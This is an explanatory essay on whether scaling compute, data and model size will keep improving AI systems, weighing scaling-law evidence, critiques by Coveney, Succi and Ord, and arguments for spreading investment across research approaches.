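# Whether scaling will deliver the expected gains in AI, and the case for spreading investment across approaches

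## The bet on scaling and the argument against it

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a system with more computing power, more data and larger models. Since about 2020 it has been the main strategy of the companies that build the most capable, or "frontier", models. Most of these are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to follow instructions and do tasks. Several of the companies' leaders expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. By early 2026 developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

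Some researchers doubt that scaling can deliver what its backers expect. Some also argue that an industry or country that stakes so much on one approach risks wasting the money and falling behind rivals who have kept working on others. They propose diversifying investment by dividing research money among approaches with different chances of failure.

### How developers make a frontier model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values (the network's weights, or parameters) and passes the results to the next layer. Training changes those values little by little to improve the output. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network pick out which parts of the preceding text matter most for what comes next.

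Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network processes a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and adjusts its weights based on the token that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the network predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, averaged over a large body of text. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss that no amount of scaling can remove is called the irreducible loss.

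A model's training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Scaling pretraining means increasing the number of parameters, the number of tokens, or both. Frontier training runs now last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

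Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. It is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn a reward become more likely. At first the rewards came mostly from people, who marked the answers they preferred. Increasingly, developers set tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since started the company SSI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. A single grade then has to serve as the training signal for all of those steps, so the model learns little from each long attempt, and training uses a great deal of compute. Scaling RL means using more tasks, more attempts and longer attempts.

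Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question or work on a task. Newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and scaling inference means letting them write more. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied immediately answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, then answered "coffee bean". A developer pays for pretraining once per model, but the extra cost of inference recurs with every question.

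Much confusion in the debate comes from using "scaling" for pretraining, later training and inference alike. The *International AI Safety Report* found that gains since January 2025 had come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from inference compute, and less from model size alone. A claim that "scaling has stopped working" may be true of one stage but not another. Sutskever thinks the term is becoming ambiguous, since a better way of using the same chips could count as scaling or simply as good research. Using better methods to reach the same ability with less compute is called algorithmic progress, and in practice it arrives together with bigger budgets. The broad sense of scaling is more useful for judging the investment, because a company buys its data centres first and divides them between training and inference later.

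### Where the bet came from

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation win in the end, by a large margin. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that drew on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that in each field, building in human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researcher, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from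 an opposing approach that applied search and learning on a larger scale.

Sutton's essay is limited evidence for today's spending. It generalises from a handful of histories and does not measure how much a given increase in compute buys. It also rests on the falling price of computation, which gave researchers far more of it for the same money. The present build-out goes well beyond what falling prices provide. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the computing capacity the industry builds was growing about threefold a year, and that each gigawatt cost $10–15 billion a year. Sutton's cases are not evidence about whether spending of that size earns a return.

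It is disputed whether LLMs are an example of the lesson. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton granted that LLMs use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would make LLMs another example of a method built on human knowledge being overtaken. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He says he wrote a memo in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", with essentially the same thesis as Sutton's: clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, including raw compute, plentiful and varied data, long training, and an objective that can keep scaling. He thinks pretraining and RL both supply such an objective. Both men can therefore cite the essay in support of scaling, but it doesn't settle which methods to scale.

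In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained networks ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as size, data and compute grew, while details of the network's shape made little difference. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law, and the power in it that determines how fast the loss falls is the scaling exponent. The team saw no sign of the curve flattening at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental conditions can give different slopes. The laws predict only loss, not how a lower loss turns into useful abilities.

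Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when it developed the early GPT models, recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, did not work well on other material. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. According to Sutskever, the scaling laws and GPT-3 together convinced the industry, and companies liked the recipe because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Spending on more chips and data would bring a fairly predictable improvement, while researchers looking for a new idea might find nothing. This partly explains why the money went to one approach, and it would have gone there even if few executives had believed that scaling alone leads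 to AGI.

### Three expectations

When people say that scaling will or will not "work", they may mean any of three expectations. The most modest is that models' abilities will keep rising. One measure of this is a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A bolder expectation is that abilities will keep rising to human-level generality, or AGI. The third is that the investment will pay for itself.

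Sutskever accepts that AI's abilities will keep rising but doubts that they will add up to the whole of intelligence. His remarks to Patel about a return to "the age of research" led many to think that he had declared scaling finished. He then clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that current methods would keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

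In February 2026, Amodei put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and his hunch was that it would take only a year or two. Yet he would not buy compute as though the timing were certain. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion. If the company committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027, and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. A company could therefore be right about the technology and still go bankrupt because its growth forecast was off by one year.

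A model that falls well short of AGI may still earn back its cost if enough people pay to use it. If a model does reach AGI, its makers may earn little from it if competition passes the gains on to customers.

In a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding compute and data to current models would lead to AGI, as TechSpot reported. This result is compatible with steady improvement, large profits, and AGI reached through some further idea. According to Teun van der Weij's summary, 67% of the respondents were academic and 19% corporate, so the people who run the largest training runs were a small minority at most. The report (AAAI, 2025) came out in March 2025, before AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

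### The argument in premises

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the field's direction, set out most of the sceptical argument in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He argued that about half a trillion dollars had been invested on a mistaken premise, that many AI companies would probably never recover their investments, and that investors and nations should back new ideas. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) supplied the part of the argument about rivals, specifically China.

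1. Scaling will return less than its backers expect.
2. Most of the money and talent in AI goes into scaling.
3. If scaling falls short, most of that money is lost.
4. Rivals who have kept other approaches alive will then move ahead.
5. Investors and governments should therefore spread their money over several approaches.

The claim about returns is technical, at least when the expected return is an ability. The claims about concentration and loss are economic, but the size of the loss depends on the technical question of whether the next approach could use the same chips and data centres. The claim about rivals is geopolitical when the rivals are states. It also assumes that one of the other approaches works and that latecomers cannot quickly copy it.

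Arguments that scaling will "fall short" often shift between meanings of the phrase. Marcus moves from the observation that AGI looks unlikely in the near term to the forecast that companies will not earn their money back. That step assumes that their revenue depends on reaching AGI. He also cites a price war among companies using much the same methods and the persistent unreliability of their products. Both would support the forecast whether or not companies reach AGI.

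Spreading investment can make sense even if scaling is likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that scaling has an 80% chance of reaching some goal. Moving a twentieth of the budget to another approach lowers that chance to 79%, since the last dollars spent on anything tend to add the least, and gives the other approach a 10% chance of succeeding where scaling fails. The overall chance of success is then 79% plus a tenth of the remaining 21%, or 81.1%. If the other approach had only a 2% chance, the total would be 79.4%, and spending the whole budget on scaling would be better. The choice therefore depends on how fast the returns to scaling diminish, how good the alternatives are, and whether they would fail for the same reasons as scaling.

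### Sceptics and defenders

The sceptics agree that something is missing, but on little else. Marcus and the founders of "neurosymbolic" companies want to combine neural networks with explicit rules and concepts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is working on world models, which are internal models that predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Sutton and David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, favour systems that learn from experience without imitating human text. Sutskever thinks that current models generalise far worse than people do and that finding out why is a research problem. Hannas and colleagues, who write as security analysts, are most concerned with what alternatives the United States would have if LLMs disappointed.

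On the other side, Amodei and those who share his view think that scaling up the existing ingredients is very likely enough. Patel made a milder case to Sutton, that LLMs may be the right starting point even if future systems learn mainly from experience. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two sides. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as giving roughly even odds that one or two big ideas still have to be found.

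## What more compute buys

The claim that scaling will return less than its backers expect starts from the scaling laws themselves. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as resources grow, but it also falls slowly. The simplest form of their law is

L(N) = A/N^α

Here L is the loss, N is the amount of one resource (parameters, data or compute), A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. To halve the loss, a developer must double N^α, which takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource. That is twice as much if α is 1, 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as much if α is 0.1, and 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much if α is 0.05.

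Kaplan and colleagues' exponents lie in that low range, at about 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one of their best-known graphs shows the loss halving only once, from 6 to 3, while compute rises a millionfold. The line looks steep because both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that it runs from corner to corner. Ord told 80,000 Hours that another halving would take another factor of a million, and that the one after that would probably be "game over".

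### The charge that scaling is unsustainable

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi, who work on computer simulation, use this arithmetic to argue against scaling in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They compare LLMs with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Its error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already consider inefficient. At an exponent of 0.1, the same improvement takes ten billion times the resources. At 0.05, the exponent for compute in LLMs, it takes 10²⁰ times.

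They conclude that the exponents are "simply too small to be sustainable", because each improvement takes too many additional resources. They treat the popular question of whether scaling will "hit a wall" as a side issue. They define a wall as the point where extra resources make the results worse, and they accept that nobody has seen this happen.

They also offer two possible reasons why the exponents are so small. Transformers may produce outputs in which large deviations are unusually common, and averaging those away takes far more data than averaging away ordinary noise. Large datasets also contain chance correlations, which become more numerous as the dataset grows. Both explanations are conjectures, and neither predicts the measured exponents.

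The comparison with simulation assumes that loss works like a numerical error. A good simulation method can bring the error as close to zero as the available compute allows, and zero error means an exact answer. A language model's loss, however, cannot fall below the irreducible loss. Coveney and Succi concede that loss is only a "pseudo-metric", and that a falling loss does not prove that a model's predictions are getting better. If loss is a poor guide to answer quality, a slow fall in loss is also weak evidence that the answers improve slowly.

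### The part of the loss that can fall

A later scaling law separates what a developer can improve from what nobody can. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss.

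Based on the formula, they advised growing models and data at about the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and trained on far fewer tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

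For Chinchilla, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, so the reducible loss is 0.247 and the total loss is 1.937. A developer with ten times the compute could split the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, using √10, or about 3.2, times as many of both. The size penalty would fall to 0.056 and the data penalty to 0.118. The reducible loss would fall by 29%, to 0.175, but the total loss would fall by less than 4%, to 1.865.

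These figures depend on the fit, and the original fit was faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of each dot in a published graph. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding one exponent to 0.28 had made the match worse. Their own fit, 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366, has somewhat larger exponents and leaves less loss to remove.

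| For a model of Chinchilla's size and data | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss with ten times the compute | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | about 100 times | about 49 times |
| Compute needed to cut it to a tenth | about 5 million times | about 400,000 times |

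The reply to Coveney and Succi is that the total loss cannot be halved and does not need to be. Half of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.97, which is far below the floor in either fit, so no amount of compute would reach it. What matters for a developer is halving the reducible part, which takes 50 to 100 times the compute. That is a steep increase, but far less than a million times.

Companies have increased compute by that much before. Ord estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. If the Chinchilla exponents held over that range, each generation roughly halved the reducible loss. Users could plainly tell the generations apart.

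Part of the objection still holds, because some uses of AI in science and engineering need errors to fall by a factor of ten, or a thousand. If lowering pretraining loss were the only way to improve reliability, the first factor of ten would take 400,000 times the compute, even under the more optimistic of the two fits. Coveney and Succi have good reason to say that nobody will reach scientific accuracy that way.

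### The pedestal

Succi and Coveney have answered the point about the floor, together with the physicist Alex Hansen. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, call the irreducible loss a "pedestal" and ask how fast the total loss falls once the pedestal is in the formula. Suppose the pedestal makes up a share p of the loss at the smallest scale, and the rest falls with an exponent of about 1/3, as in the Chinchilla fit. The total is then proportional to

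p + (1 − p)/N^(1/3)

While N is small, the second term dominates and the loss falls quickly. Once N is much larger than ((1 − p)/p)³, the pedestal dominates and the effective exponent falls towards zero. With a pedestal of only 1%, this happens at an N of about a million, far below the scale of any modern model. They conclude that the unsustainably small exponents, not the larger Chinchilla ones, are relevant to the performance of today's LLMs.

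The algebra is sound, but it describes the total loss, most of which no model can remove. It gives an effective exponent for compute of about 0.02 for Chinchilla, even lower than the 0.05 that started the argument. But a perfect predictor of text would have a total loss only 13% below Chinchilla's, so no successor could look much better on this measure, whatever it had learned. Ord runs into the same problem when he treats the bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve as a sign that scaling is even worse than a power law, because adding a constant floor to a power law produces that kind of bend.

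Succi and colleagues draw a second argument from a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. In this theory, the data have thousands of coordinates but vary in only d independent ways. A model with N parameters can be pictured as dividing this d-dimensional space into N cells and fitting a straight-line approximation inside each. The width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line fit to a smooth function scales as the square of the width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent α is therefore about 4/d, which is below 0.1 whenever d is greater than 40. For jagged data it would be smaller still. Succi and colleagues mention a d of around 100 for language models, which implies an exponent of about 0.04.

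This doesn't establish that the exponent must stay below 0.1, though it is an attractive explanation of why progress is slow. Succi and colleagues introduce 4/d as a lower bound, so the actual exponent could be higher. After subtracting the irreducible loss, Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for parameters would correspond to a d of about 12, so either the estimate of 100 for d or the simple picture of cells is wrong for these models.

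Other theories allow for higher exponents. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, a 2024 paper, predicts that the exponent for data could reach 0.5, compared with measured values of 0.28 and 0.37. Halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as many tokens at 0.28 and would take four times as many at 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods that raise the exponents. Ord assumes that better methods only lower the constant in front of the law, but recent research suggests that some help large models more than small ones, which amounts to a higher exponent.

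### How far the curves can be trusted

Extrapolating from fitted scaling curves is risky. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla data and a set from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other curves that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

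Some of that spread came from fitting programs that stop short of the best answer, but the rest remains even with better fitting. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum but whose predictions differed by a factor of 75. A small change in the assumed floor can offset a small change in the exponent over the range that researchers have measured, but the curves diverge beyond it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 study, likewise found that the Chinchilla formula predicted large runs worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs grew.

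This uncertainty should trouble both supporters and critics of scaling. A company planning a training run 300 times larger than its experiments cannot predict the cost of reaching a target loss to within a factor of ten, and critics who extrapolate an exponent over ten or twenty powers of ten go much further beyond the data.

Many companies accept a somewhat higher loss for their training budget to get a model that is cheaper to run. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, but these companies train smaller models on far more data.

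### From loss to ability

Customers pay for correct answers and finished work, and a small change in loss can accompany a noticeable change in both. By the original Chinchilla formula, Gopher's loss should be about 1.99 and Chinchilla's 1.94, a difference of less than 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

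*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a simple model to connect reducible loss to the error rate. It assumes that answering a question takes T tokens in a row and that one wrong token spoils the answer. If L is the reducible loss on those tokens, the chance of getting each one right is e^(−L), and the chance of getting all of them right is e^(−LT). With a loss of 0.01 and ten tokens, an AI system answers about 90% of questions correctly, and halving the loss raises that to 95%. When errors are rare, the error rate is close to L times T, so halving the error rate means halving the reducible loss. The paper estimates that this takes about 90 times the training compute, in line with the 50 to 100 times in the table above.

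The same model explains why scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near 100%. A critic who looks only at the last stretch can mistake it for the end of progress. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and took a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. Shukla found that going from 90% to 95% would need more than five times the compute "for just five additional percentage points". But those five points would halve the number of wrong answers. By the loss-based estimate, a halving takes 90 times the compute, so Shukla's figures make scaling look unusually efficient at that point. The curve then flattens because it has a ceiling at about 95%, as any curve fitted to a percentage must have a ceiling.

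Using more compute for inference also brings diminishing returns on such tests. Ord discusses a chart OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, showing the model's accuracy on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rises along a nearly straight line, but compute is on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. Ord notes that computer scientists normally take such rapid growth in compute as a sign that a method is close to brute force.

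### Cheap models and expensive ones

If each improvement costs many times the last, a company that spends far more than its rivals may get little for it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, worked out how little. They compare a developer whose spending on each new model grows 3.57-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. They call the second developer's models "meek". Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from algorithmic progress, which makes each unit of compute go 2.8 times as far. They combine hardware, algorithms and spending into one quantity, effective compute, and use a version of the Chinchilla law with the split between parameters and data already optimised:

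L = 1.7 + 1,070/C^0.155

Effective compute, C, grows 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the big spender. Both start at the same point, and the gap in loss between them widens to a peak of about 0.20 after a little more than three years. It then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the big spender reaches the flat part of the curve first and the meek developer follows.

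The choice of numbers affects the timing of this result more than its shape. With the much smaller exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' law, the peak comes after about ten years. The big spender also cannot keep increasing its spending at the assumed rate for long. A training run would cost it about $340 million after ten years, which is realistic, but more than $100 trillion after twenty. If spending growth stops earlier, the gap closes sooner.

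Gundlach and colleagues judge whether such gaps matter by estimating how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to read to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% risk of error. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens at the peak gap and more than 200 after twenty years. In the earlier Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the total loss by less than 4%, yet by the same formula the observer would need only 37 tokens, or a sentence or two, to detect the difference.

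Gundlach and colleagues' forecasting model predicts faster convergence for people who only want to run an AI model. They estimate that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows about ninefold a year. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times the training compute, because it is also trained on more data, so a small cut in running costs closes a large gap in training compute.

The researchers found mixed evidence. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best models overall had been narrowing. When the researchers compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or even widening, but they called those data inconclusive.

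They also acknowledge where the theory stops applying. It assumes that models converge because they all approach the same fixed target, the distribution of human text. RL and training on model-generated data change that target. A model that learns from its own attempts at solving problems may pick up skills that human text doesn't contain, and a limit on how well it can predict text does not limit those skills.

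### One trend, two gaps

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson joined Fogelson and Brown in showing that convergence depends on what one measures. They write P(C) for performance as a function of effective compute. The fixed-budget developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and the frontier developer's by a larger factor b. Performance converges on a given measure if

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)

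shrinks to zero as the number of years t grows, where C₀ is the starting level of compute. This always happens if the measure has an upper limit, since both developers approach the same limit. On a measure without one, it happens only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given reasonably regular growth). The logarithms of the two developers' compute grow in a fixed ratio, and taking a second logarithm turns the fixed ratio into a fixed difference. Anything that grows faster than that leaves a widening gap. Very few useful abilities grow as slowly as a double logarithm, so in practice the question is whether the measure has a ceiling.

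Their example uses the trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They assume that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months, the long-run rate METR had reported. A developer who keeps spending what GPT-4 cost in 2023 moves along the same curve at 55% of the speed. For each date, a second curve gives the chance that a model completes a task of a given length. The code they published with the paper produces these figures:

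| | Frontier, start of 2027 | Fixed budget, start of 2027 | Frontier, start of 2031 | Fixed budget, start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | about 1,040 hours | 16 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 87% | 53% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 67% | 26% | 99% | 77% |

Over four years, the gap in time horizon grows from about 8 hours to more than 1,000, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to 8. Both changes follow from the same assumed trend. Fogelson and colleagues present the curves as an illustration, and the dates are probably too late for the frontier, since METR reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

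The gap between the two models closes in success rates but widens in relative failure rates. In 2027 the fixed-budget model fails at one-hour tasks about three and a half times as often as the frontier model, and in 2031 more than 30 times as often. A company that can tolerate one failure in twelve will find the two models nearly equal, but a company that has to pay for every failure will find the frontier model's advantage growing. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with two software engineers. One who checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right will notice less and less difference between models, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible job will keep gaining from bigger models.

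Chess programs keep getting stronger with more compute, but their chance of beating a human can't exceed 100%. A program on a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people has no reason to buy a stronger one.

### What a small exponent leaves open

A small exponent means that steady progress through pretraining alone requires budgets that keep multiplying. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a frontier developer's effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, and the reducible loss falls by about 31% a year. If spending stayed flat instead of tripling each year, improvements in hardware and algorithms would still reduce that loss by about 19% a year. A company that has to justify the growth in spending must therefore show what the faster decline is worth, which the scaling law does not measure.

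The exponent is a much weaker guide to how fast useful abilities will grow. Fogelson and colleagues describe a task as a chain of steps, each with the same small chance of a fatal error. At an error rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the rate to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps, doubling the time horizon. If halving the error rate requires 90 times the compute, and compute grows 11-fold a year, the horizon would double about every 22 months. In their example it doubles every seven months, which is three times as fast, and METR's more recent figure is six times as fast.

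The falling pretraining loss must leave much of the difference unexplained. Mistakes matter less in real tasks than in the chain, because a model that runs its own code can notice and fix them. RL and longer reasoning can also make a model more reliable at particular tasks without making it better at predicting internet text. Coveney and Succi leave all of this out of their calculation. They use exponents from 2020, from models that had only been pretrained, and set reasoning models aside. Their calculation is a good argument against expecting pretraining alone to produce highly reliable systems, but it gives little support to the prediction that abilities will stop rising.

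The scaling exponent also can't be used to predict whether scaling will produce AGI. If current models lack some ability because text or the training method cannot supply it, a larger exponent would not help. If they lack nothing essential, a small exponent would only make AGI more expensive.

Investors can infer little about their return from the exponent unless they know what customers will pay for. Ord acknowledges that revenue might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, fast enough to make ever larger training runs worthwhile. If customers need an ability only up to a certain level, a lead gained through compute is temporary, because cheaper models will reach that level and take the business. If customers always want models that can handle longer tasks or fail less often, the lead can last. The same distinction applies to governments that restrict a rival's access to chips.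 In some markets, the contract goes to whichever model scores highest, so a developer can win with a lead too small for the customer to notice in use.

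## Where the recent gains came from

Falling pretraining loss cannot explain how quickly models' time horizons have grown, so much of the improvement must have another source. Defenders of scaling can attribute it to the compute that developers have since used for RL and inference. Sceptics can answer that progress continued only because of a new idea, the reasoning model, after larger pretraining runs had begun to produce disappointing results.

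### When progress sped up

Single tests are poor at showing a change of pace, because models soon score close to 100% on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and tests on one scale. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They gave each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted the formula

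score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The formula can compare models scored on different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. The team fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit placed GPT-5 about one unit of ability above GPT-4.

The best models' ability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. On its own, this is weak evidence of an acceleration, because the method used to detect it also found one in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, though the estimated acceleration began several months before the first of them.

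### What reinforcement learning adds

RL turns a pretrained LLM into a reasoning model by reinforcing the chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. The model must already succeed some of the time, because if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho thinks such training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. The new method worked because developers had already scaled up pretraining.

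Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* separates two effects of this training by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. The reasoning model did somewhat better with answers of equal length, but most of the gain came from its ability to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. The extra training added only about 1% to the compute used to train such early reasoning models, but each answer that is 30 times longer costs 30 times as much to generate.

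To estimate how much compute further gains require, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, is consistent with this estimate.

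Ord then asked how much more inference or RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took roughly 100 times the pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold. RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference for the same gain, so RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold.

| Gain | Pretraining compute | Inference compute | RL compute |
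|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | no estimate | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

RL was cheap to scale up at first because developers had spent so little on it. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord concluded that RL could grow another 10 or 100 times before it became too expensive. A year later METR found time horizons doubling faster than before, so the expected slowdown had not arrived. Developers do not publish how much of that remaining growth they have used.

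The bottom row of the table is much less certain than the top one because it combines two rough ratios. One of the studies behind the inference figure used board games, and the RL ratio comes from one company's models, mostly on one kind of test.

### Why RL scales slowly, and who pays

Ord's first explanation was that RL teaches a model very little per attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimated that a model can learn between a thousandth and a millionth as much information from an hour of RL as from an hour of pretraining. In the online discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, a reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency would increase the compute RL needs without making its curve flatter. For the curve to flatten, RL must become less efficient as training continues.

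Ord replied that one cause might be that answers get longer during training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, answer length grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope. Developers could limit this effect by controlling the length of answers. The reader also expected better training data to help, and guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, well short of a million-fold.

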